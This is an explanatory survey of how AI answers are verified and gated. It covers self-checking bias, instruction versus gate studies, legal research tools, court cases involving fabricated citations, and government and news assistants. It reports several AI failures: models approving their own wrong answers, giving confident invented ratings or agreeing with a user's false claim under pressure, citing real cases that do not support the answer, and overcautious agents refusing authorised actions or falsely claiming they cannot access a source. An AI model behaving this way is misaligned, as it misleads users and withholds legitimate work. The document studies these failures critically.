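A model that misreads "up to three days" as a minimum when it writes an answer may misread it again when it checks that answer. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with questions about medical images. Six small open models each checked wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each model was in general, every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a checker that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

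Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, since the model repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. Repair loops made the problem worse. After five rounds of checking and revising, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the data set, were still wrong but approved by the checker, and only 1.5% to 5.9% had become correct.

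Checking was more selective when the answer was turned into a narrow question about the evidence. For example, instead of asking "Is this claim supported?", a help desk could ask "Does line 1 set a minimum or a maximum?" without showing the checker the claim. In Jin and colleagues' test, this method caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The test used images, which may be harder to check than text, so the effects may differ in size for citations.

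Using a different model makes the check somewhat more independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one of those reviews plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Different models also share errors. Song cites an analysis of one leaderboard in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

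Shared errors limit what a developer can gain by adding more checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems that show an answer only if every check accepts it. In a simple case, let b be the share of wrong claims that every checker accepts because of a common blind spot, and let a be the chance that each checker independently accepts any other wrong claim. The share of wrong claims that survives k checks is

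b + (1 − b)aᵏ

Suppose every check misses the same 5% of wrong claims (b = 5%), and each check independently misses 20% of the rest (a = 20%). One check then lets through 24% of the wrong claims, and three let through 5.8%. Adding more checks can't reduce this below 5%. Each extra check also rejects some good claims. If each one independently rejects 10% of them, only 73% pass all three.

A developer can estimate what share of errors a checker misses only by testing it on mistakes the writing model really makes, because planted errors may be easier to catch. The test also needs repeating when the writing model improves. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject, while stronger models' wrong answers contained fewer contradictions. A checker that performed well on last year's model may therefore miss a larger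 share of a better model's errors.

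## Which works better on the same questions, an instruction or a gate?

Most tests so far used different questions for instructions and gates, so their results are hard to compare. Hintsanen, whose support-deficit gate was mentioned earlier, tested an instruction and a gate on the same questions, separately and together.

### Fifty questions and four set-ups

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions by hand, ten for each of five conditions:

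- The supplied text answers the question.
- There is no text, or the text doesn't contain the answer.
- Two sources contradict each other.
- The text is on the right topic but lacks the answer.
- The question has no answer in the text, and the prompt demands a confident one.

The system should answer the first ten questions and refuse the other 40. Three OpenAI models answered them with no refusal rule, with an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, with a gate, and with both. In the last set-up, the system refused if either the model declined or the gate blocked the answer. These are the shares of questions that each system handled correctly:

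| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 94% | 76% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 98% | 80% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 98% | 82% | 98% |

The instruction beat the gate on every model. A system that refused all 50 questions would score 80%, about the same as the gate, but its errors would all be refusals of the ten answerable questions. The gate let all ten through and failed to refuse between 9 and 12 of the other 40. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o refused all 40, but each also refused one question that the text answered.

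Hintsanen concludes that neither method was sufficient alone. The table supports this only weakly, because adding the gate to the instruction improved one model's result by one question and left the other two unchanged. The study lists results that would count against the design, including a larger test in which the combination produces no fewer unsupported answers than the instruction alone. In this test, that was already true for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

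### How a consistent answer passes the gate

The gate computes a score S from three measures, each between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

- A is the share of three separately generated answers that agree with the majority.
- P measures how much of the answer's wording stays the same when the question is rephrased.
- C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text.

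The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55, so an answer passes if A + P + C is at least 1.35.

When two sources contradicted each other, the gate let through seven of the ten answers from each model, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The models had picked one source and kept to it. These answers scored at least 0.67 on A, 0.46 on P and 0.26 on C. An answer with all three minimum scores would have an S of 1 − 1.39/3, or about 0.54, which is just low enough to pass.

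The same would happen with the question about a fourth remote day. If the model writes "Yes, with manager approval" every time, A and P are high, and C is high too because line 2 of the handbook contains those words. The score doesn't reflect that the finance memo forbids the fourth day. With the instruction, both models refused all ten of these questions. Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for contradictions between the sources.

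### A refusal floor without a guarantee

A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, the set about common misconceptions, and supplied no text at all. Every question therefore called for a refusal:

| Model | Refused with instruction | Refused with gate | Refused with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 99% | 100% |

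The gate clearly helped the weakest model. The instruction's 62% may be slightly too low. The program counted a response as a refusal only if it began with the word "abstain", so a plain "I don't know" would have counted as an answer.

Hintsanen says the gate provides an abstention floor that does not depend on the model's capability. This is a fair summary of the results, but the formula doesn't guarantee such a floor. Without any text, C is 0, and an answer passes if A + P is at least 1.35. If all three answers agree, A is 1, so P only has to reach 0.35. A few answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did pass.

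More might pass if the answers were short. Two long sentences rarely have the same wording, but a model can easily produce "three days" twice. The gate also weakens if the developer turns off random sampling, since the three answers may then always be identical. A developer who wants a guarantee for this case can have code refuse, without a score, whenever the search returns no passages.

GPT-4o-mini refused 100% of the questions with the instruction alone but 98% with the instruction and the gate together. Adding a gate to the same outputs can't reduce the number of refusals, so the two set-ups probably used separately generated answers. Differences of one or two questions between set-ups may therefore be due to chance.

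### How much the comparison can show

Ten questions per condition are too few to measure low error rates. A system that fails on a quarter of such questions would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. One author wrote the questions, the study tried only one wording of the instruction, and OpenAI has since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

The gate is also a poor example of its kind. C measures shared words, so it can miss a change of meaning, like the string tests in the last section. The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question, and Hintsanen presents it as a research design, not a product. The sufficiency classifiers in the earlier section on gates read the question and passages together and need far fewer calls. The study therefore shows that an instruction beat this gate on these models, but it provides little evidence about better gates.

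### An instruction that stopped almost everything

A more recent comparison favours the gate, though it concerns agents, which are models that act through tools. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) simulated tasks such as processing a bonus or deleting a database. In 120 scenarios the agent was supposed to stop because it lacked a required detail, couldn't confirm the state of the system, or had no authorisation. In 24 matched scenarios it had what it needed and was supposed to act.

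The gate ran before each tool call. Code checked that the required details were present and queried the system's state, and a separate GPT-4o model judged whether the user had authorised the action. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hazardous actions stopped and the second is the share of authorised actions carried out:

| Model | No rule | Instruction | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
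| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

With the instruction, GPT-4o carried out only 1 of the 24 authorised actions and Claude Opus 4.6 only 2. Both kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The same instruction improved both figures for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer therefore can't predict from one model how another will respond to an instruction. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) also found that compliance varied by model, from 43.5% to 89.5%. Gemini 3 Flash followed one imperative rule 100% of the time, but only 34% of the time when the prompt also mentioned a low penalty for breaking it.

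Something besides the gate probably affected the results with the gate. A gate can only stop actions, yet Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 79.2% of the authorised actions with the gate and 29.2% with no rule. Each set-up had its own system prompt, which may explain part of the gain.

The gate's task was also easier than judging whether a source supports a claim. Code can test whether a payroll request names an employee, much as it can test whether a cited identifier is on a list. Judging whether a request is authorised is closer to judging support, but the matched scenarios stated the authorisation explicitly, whereas a handbook may support a claim only in part.

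### Instructions and blocked words in Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using any of the forbidden words on its card. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models play it with 194 Italian cards. They compared an instruction with three ways of intervening while the model writes:

- Blocking in advance sets the probability of every token related to a forbidden word to zero.
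- Blocking during writing lets the model finish each word, checks it, and backs up if it is forbidden.
- Altering internal representations finds a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) for each forbidden word, and pushes the activations away from those patterns.

The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules of the game:

| Model | No restriction | Instruction | Blocked in advance | Blocked during writing | Altered representations |
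|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 55.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% | Not tested |

Blocking kept out nearly all the forbidden words, but gpt-oss-20b with reasoning still did better with the instruction. Under blocking, the model more often wrote the target word, which the rules also forbid but the software hadn't blocked. This happened in 7.7% of descriptions with blocking in advance and 12.4% with blocking during writing, compared with 2.1% with the instruction. Adding the target word to the blocked list would prevent most of these failures, and blocking would then probably beat the instruction.

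Blocking also affected words that had nothing to do with the rule. One card's forbidden phrase contained the common Italian words "per" and "la", and blocking it in advance removed 2,171 tokens from the model's vocabulary. Of the descriptions written under blocking, 6.35% switched into another language. Altering the representations caused such switches in 44.83% of descriptions, and it does not guarantee that a forbidden word is excluded, since it only makes the word less likely.

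People guessed the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under blocking and 23.4% of those written under the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking produces more precise paraphrases. Descriptions that contained the target word may also have contributed to the difference.

The comparison applies fairly well to valid pointers, because code can detect an unlisted source number just as it can detect a forbidden word. It also shows a side effect shared by citation masks, which can turn an invented source into a real but irrelevant one. It applies poorly to support and refusal, because a mask can't enforce them.

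### When the user demands an answer

An employee may reject a refusal and write, "I need a yes or no about home internet." Hintsanen tested GPT-4o-mini on ten questions that came with such a demand. It answered five when it had neither safeguard, one with the gate, and none with the instruction.

Ten questions are too few to show how firmly an instruction holds, and stronger demands have more effect. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) asked seven models to rate a speaker's pain from 1 to 10 from a transcript alone. The speakers had one hand in cold or warm water while they read neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." They confirmed that the words contained no usable information about pain. A simple classifier could predict pain somewhat better than chance from the sound of the voice, but not from the text.

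Under ordinary prompts, six of the models declined 99% to 100% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B declined 90.7% of the time. Another prompt stated that a physician needed a rating immediately and that "Refusing or abstaining is not an option in this workflow". One model's refusal rate ranged from 18% to 100% across versions of this type of demand that differed only in wording.

Most models gave a number with low confidence when forced to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B gave confident invented ratings in 53% and 76% of cases, compared with at most 15% for the others, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash had behaved as well as the stronger models under ordinary prompts, so developers also have to test prompts that demand a rating. The demand was part of the prompt that set the task, so the study doesn't show whether a refusal rule in the system prompt would still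 work if a user later demanded a rating.

Pressure can also make a model refuse too often. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected wrong answers that four open models gave without documents. They then supplied passages and had a user insist on the model's own wrong answer (c): "I'm certain the answer is c. Please confirm it." In some cases the passages contained the correct answer, and in others they were on topic but did not.

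| Model | Change in refusals when the answer was missing | Change in accuracy when the answer was present |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +41.3 points | −12.6 points |
| Qwen3.5 | +21.1 points | −3.5 points |
| Gemma 4 | −1.5 points | −2.4 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Almost none | −32.9 points |

Insistence from the user made gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 more cautious when the answer was missing, which was correct. When the answer was present, Nemotron often repeated the user's claim. Gpt-oss missed 67 questions that it had answered correctly without the insistence, refusing on 34 and repeating the claim on only 19. If an employee at a help desk insists that the limit is five days, one model might refuse to answer and another might agree, even though line 1 of the handbook states the limit.

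The request to confirm may explain some of these refusals. A model that says it cannot confirm five days is declining to endorse a false claim, but the scoring can count this as a refusal. Pagadala and colleagues also point out that they changed the speaker and the wording together, so the test can't separate the two effects.

The demand can't influence a gate that doesn't receive it. A sufficiency classifier that reads only "Does the company pay for home internet?" and the passages returns the same result however hard the employee presses. But it can't undo a refusal that the pressure caused, because a gate can't pass an answer the model didn't write.

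### If either part can refuse

Many systems combine an instruction with a gate and refuse if either one calls for it. Suppose that the instruction wrongly refuses 10% of answerable questions and the gate 5%. If the gate's wrong refusals all fall on questions that the instruction also refuses, the total stays at 10%. If they never overlap, it is 15%. If the two are independent, it is

0.10 + 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 14.5%

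An unsupported answer gets through only if both parts miss it. If the instruction misses 20% of unanswerable questions and the gate misses 10%, independent errors leave 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. If the gate's misses are all among the instruction's, 10% remain. (The share could even fall to zero if the two never missed the same question, but a developer has no reason to expect that.)

With 1,000 questions, of which the documents answer 800, these rates give:

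| System | Unsupported answers (of 200) | Wrong refusals (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 40 | 80 |
| Gate alone | 20 | 40 |
| Both, with independent errors | 4 | 116 |
| Both, with errors that coincide as far as possible | 20 | 80 |

When the errors coincide, the combination is worse than the gate alone. It lets through the same 20 unsupported answers and refuses 40 more questions that the documents answer.

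The errors probably overlap, because a passage that misleads the model writing the answer, such as a sentence about internet access in hotels, can also mislead the classifier that checks the evidence. Hintsanen's data are too sparse to measure the overlap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the instruction missed 2 of the 40 questions that called for refusal, and the gate missed 12. If the errors were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 0.6, and the combined system missed one.

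A separate checking model may reduce the overlap. *EduGuard* (2026), a tutoring system for programming students, checks its answers with an entailment model. Removing that model nearly doubled the hallucination rate, and having the writing model check itself instead also made results worse. As in Song's test of mixed reviewers, though, the separate model may help because it is a better checker rather than because it is more independent.

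*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) reports a larger test of an instruction combined with structure. Three small models each received up to 1,000 questions under several conditions. With the instruction to abstain, they answered at most 1% of the questions when the passages lacked the answer. Structure may have contributed to this result, because a grammar forced every response to include a decision to answer or abstain. Even without the instruction, two of the three models answered fewer than 4%.

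The harder condition included a passage that Setiawan had altered to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing a singer's name. With the instruction, the models still answered 41.6% of these questions. Setiawan then added a second check, which asked the model the same question without any passages. If it gave a confident answer, the system used that answer to test the first one:

| System | Answers when a passage is false | Refuses questions it can answer from correct passages |
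|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 41.6% | 0% by definition |
| Instruction, and refuse if the two answers differ | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Instruction, and refuse if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

The value of the second check depends on how common false passages are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions retrieve a false passage and the model can answer the other 950 correctly. Comparing the two answers would prevent about 14 wrong answers but cause about 473 wrong refusals. Testing for contradiction would also prevent about 14 wrong answers but cause about 295 wrong refusals. Setiawan presents both as diagnostic tests, not methods to deploy.

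Such a check would work especially badly for a company help desk, because the model has no memory of the company's handbook. If the model gives no confident answer without the handbook, the check does nothing. But if it confidently answers two remote days because that is what companies usually allow, the check rejects the correct answer of three.

An answer based on a false passage can also comply with a "cite or refuse" rule, since a supported claim can still be false. The developer has to correct the document or keep it out of the collection.

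A developer can instead have the system refuse only when both the instruction and the gate call for refusal. With the rates in the first example, wrong refusals would fall to 0.5% if the errors were independent, but missed refusals would rise to 28%. Hintsanen also suggests letting the gate overrule the instruction when S is very low. But a model that consistently repeats one side of a contradiction can get a very low S, so the gate could overrule correct refusals in the cases where the instruction works best.

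A developer can choose between these designs by running the instruction and the gate separately on the same labelled questions, recording both decisions for each question, and counting the errors they share. The counts have to come from the same generated answers. The test set should include contradictory documents, passages that are on topic but lack the answer, and users who insist on an answer.

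## What has happened in deployed products?

A developer can test an instruction and a gate separately, but an outsider testing the finished product sees only its answers. Katerenchuk and colleagues described how they trained their banking assistant, and Anthropic documents part of its citation function, but most companies publish less. Outside evidence comes mainly from independent tests, court rulings and news reports, which often show that an answer was wrong but not which part of the system failed.

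### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Starting in October 2023, they introduced assistants that search their collections and write answers with citations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its assistant CoCounsel would answer from reliable sources or not at all, a "cite or refuse" rule.

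In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these products on 202 legal questions. 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not pick the ones that produced the worst answers. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had only the written criteria, gave the same verdict on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

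An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim it was cited for. It counted as incomplete if the product declined to answer, didn't address the question, or left key claims without a citation.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
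| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | About 18% | About 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to fewer than four in ten questions, and nearly half of those answers were false or unsupported. The product searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, not court decisions or statutes. Where those articles didn't cover a question, declining to answer was correct under a "cite or refuse" rule, even though it didn't help the lawyer.

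Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's averaged 219. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a single false claim, and longer answers contain more claims, so this measure puts Westlaw at a disadvantage.

GPT-4, which was given no documents, hallucinated more often than the legal products. But its prompt included an instruction not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it refuse less often. The comparison may therefore overstate how much retrieval reduced hallucination.

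### Working links to the wrong law

When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case that another judge had decided. They suspect that the search matched "Luther" to the plaintiff's surname. The citation linked to a real case, so it met LexisNexis's promise in the narrowest sense. They point out that by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also be free of hallucinations.

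Many errors cited a real case that did not support the answer. Westlaw's assistant said that the Supreme Court had decided in *Robers v. United States* that collateral taken by a lender counts as returned loan money, when the court had decided the opposite. In another answer, it attributed a company's announcement to the court hearing a case against the company. Lexis+ AI presented the decision in *Arturo D.* as current law while citing the later decision that overturned it. A lawyer who clicks on any of these links has to read the case to discover the mistake.

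Westlaw's assistant also stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the software may add citations after it writes the answer and drop any case that Westlaw's database marks as no longer good law. Thomson Reuters published little about the design, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the filter removed the citation that could have alerted readers to the problem and left the false claim in place. A filter that rejects a citation should also remove or recheck the claim that depended on it.

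Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's assistant three times, then granted it after they published their first results. According to TaxProf Blog, the company objected that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product to test for legal research. After the researchers added Westlaw's results, it thanked them but maintained that its internal tests showed lower rates of hallucination. LexisNexis released a second version of its product and said that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. Code can support a promise about links, but LexisNexis did not promise that the linked case supports the answer.

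The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025. Magesh and colleagues reported the same range of 17% to 33%, but the figures describe products from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study doesn't cover LexisNexis's Protégé, from January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025.

### Newer tests of legal tools

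In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers working without AI. Its *VLAIR* used 200 research questions about US law. The products scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The legal products averaged 76% for citing reliable and relevant authorities, and ChatGPT scored 70%.

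An accuracy of 80% doesn't show how many of the other answers were false and how many were refusals. Some products did report that they couldn't find the right documents, and technical faults left seven questions without a response. The largest vendors are also missing from the results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw and Lexis on a narrow task. Both companies sell tools that survey the law of all fifty states at once. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled.

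| Tool | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of listed laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, a research tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool found most of the laws but also reported many that the tables didn't contain. Lexis's tool made fewer false claims but missed most of the laws. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Alabama has a statute that allows this, but Lexis's tool left Alabama off its list. Alaska has none, but Westlaw's tool answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the state's code.

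The test counted a state missing from Lexis's list as a "no", and a lawyer would probably read the list the same way. A survey tool that finds nothing for Alabama should report that it found nothing, because leaving Alabama out suggests that the state has no such law.

The scores for the commercial tools may be too low. Afane and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop STARA, checked its apparent errors against the statutes. Many turned out to be omissions by the Department of Labor, and correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not make the same correction for Westlaw and Lexis. They also had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query.

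There is less evidence about how often the current general assistants cite the wrong case. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that don't support the stated principle, and gave an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri as an example. Thomson Reuters (2026) published its own evaluation in August and argued that a single accuracy score hides differences that matter in legal work. This is a fair criticism of the Vals AI figures, but a vendor's test of its own system can't replace an independent one.

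### When none of the available cases fits

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested current models, though not legal products, on a question that all these tools face. Each item contains a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, and five statements of what the cited case decided. The model has to choose the right statement or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case.

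Six general language models chose a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of those items, with Gemini 3.8 Flash lowest and the much older GPT-4o-mini highest. In one item about legal remedies, all six chose the same wrong statement, and shared errors like this limit the value of a second checker.

Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong statement in 30.1% of the items that had no correct one, but it answered "none of these" in 26.2% of the items that had a correct one. Each general model made the second error in fewer than 8% of those items. Compared with Gemini, Jev avoided about 129 wrong citations but caused at least 660 more needless abstentions. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong citation does more than five times as much harm as an extra lookup. Many lawyers might accept it, since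 a wrong citation can lead to sanctions.

The system made half as many wrong citations when it accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed. A person had to review the disagreements.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed many documents with invented cases, but most of these filings provide little evidence about legal research tools. Afane and colleagues cite earlier reports of more than 400 court cases worldwide with citations or statutes that AI had fabricated, and attribute the incidents largely to consumer chatbots. Demir cites a more recent count from a public tracker, which lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone cited a real authority for a point that it doesn't support. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI without such an error, so these counts can't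 be turned into error rates.

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* shows that repeated AI review does not guarantee real citations. Of the 60 cases cited, 14 did not exist, even after three rounds of review with AI. On 5 February 2026, a federal judge in New York struck the filings and entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client. The ruling, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), describes a lawyer who kept filing unchecked citations despite court orders and threats of sanctions. Looking up each case in a legal database would have exposed the invented ones, since they would have no entry.

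AI tools can help find such errors, but their warnings still need checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and built a test from 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs with errors inserted by the researchers. GPT-5, working as a multi-step agent, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, and people without a subscription to a commercial legal database are at a disadvantage in checking what it flags.

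### Invented quotations from real cases

A commercial legal product, Westlaw's CoCounsel, featured in *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. A court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, which produced the first draft of a brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours and filed it, then repeated the process for a reply brief.

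The judges found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them, although all three sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld one. The disputed rule increases the sentence of a defendant who led others in a crime. The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, replaced him, and referred him for possible discipline.

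The lawyer conceded that AI had produced the false quotations. The court relied on this admission and did not examine the software, so the ruling doesn't establish whether CoCounsel checks quotations or how such a check might have failed. A string search against the cited sources would have caught all three quotations. Catching the false account of *Washington* requires a human reader or a model that can distinguish "upheld" from "reversed".

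The problem has continued. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Air Canada and MyCity

In November 2022, a customer whose grandmother had died asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out such claims after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

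In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt for its chatbot's wrong answer. Air Canada argued that he could have found the right rule on the page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not, so a working link did not excuse the wrong answer. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. We therefore can't tell from the case whether a citation rule failed.

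New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners, according to the Associated Press article *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). Five months later, reporters tested it for The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). When they asked whether a restaurant could refuse cash, the chatbot answered that it could and that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash. In fact, the city council had passed a law in 2020 that required them to accept it.

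The bot also said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Wilkins recounts in *Fight City Hall* that the bot cited the city's information about tips, then drew a conclusion that didn't follow, so it misused a source that was available. The answer about cash is harder to explain because the search may have missed the law, the collection may have lacked it, or the model may have ignored it. StateScoop reports that the city built the bot on Microsoft's cloud platform, but that doesn't reveal how the bot chose its sources or when it was supposed to refuse.

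A system whose search returns nothing relevant can truthfully say "I found no regulations", but to say "There are no regulations" it needs either a source stating that there are none, or a complete collection and a reliable search.

The mayor admitted that some of the New York City chatbot's answers were wrong but kept it online. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that the city added disclaimers, corrected some answers, and apparently limited the questions the bot would take. The disclaimers told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice, although much of its purpose was to tell business owners about the rules. The city had taken the bot down by 4 February 2026.

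### GOV.UK Chat

The British government's Digital Service has published more about GOV.UK Chat, its assistant for questions about public services such as free childcare. Lloyd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister's reply to a parliamentary question, states that the assistant's answers draw only on guidance from the GOV.UK website. The team worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on guardrails against misuse.

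Limiting the sources doesn't ensure that the answer follows them, so the team measures this separately. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six evaluation criteria, including whether the response strictly follows the retrieved guidance. The documentation for *govuk-chat-evaluation* describes a tool that tests individual components by comparing their output with the expected output. If an answer about childcare is wrong, the team can check whether the search found the right page before looking for a fault in the model that wrote the answer.

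The service began with problems similar to those of other assistants. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the first trial was less accurate than GOV.UK requires and produced a few invented answers, mostly to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Later versions ask a follow-up question when a request is ambiguous, instead of guessing or refusing. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that users in two later pilots appreciated being able to check answers at their source.

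In its pilots, GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope, according to Government Transformation Magazine's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. The team reviewed more than 1,000 questions and answers by hand. The answer rate doesn't show how many of the unanswered 12% were needless refusals.

An answer drawn only from official guidance can still be misleading. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a reported case in which a government assistant that drew only on GOV.UK guidance left out a threshold that could change the result for the user. It also didn't ask for the information needed to apply the threshold. Checking each sentence against its source would not catch this omission, which is the same fault as quoting the handbook's three-day limit without the line about a manager's approval.

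### News and AI search

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large audit of how AI assistants answer questions about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, which include attributing a false claim to a news organisation, were the most common cause and were significant in 31% of answers. According to the EBU's press release, EBU (2025), 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy.

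Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants each stayed below 25%. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. The audit covered only finished answers, so it can't show whether Gemini's search, its model or its way of displaying links caused the gap.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares the results with those of a BBC study from February 2025. For questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants have changed since then, so the figures may not describe today's versions.

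The EBU and BBC also treat needless refusal as a fault. Their companion guide lists refusing legitimate news questions alongside inventing links and making false statements about whether a source is available. An assistant that says "I can't access that article" when it can is refusing needlessly and giving a false reason.

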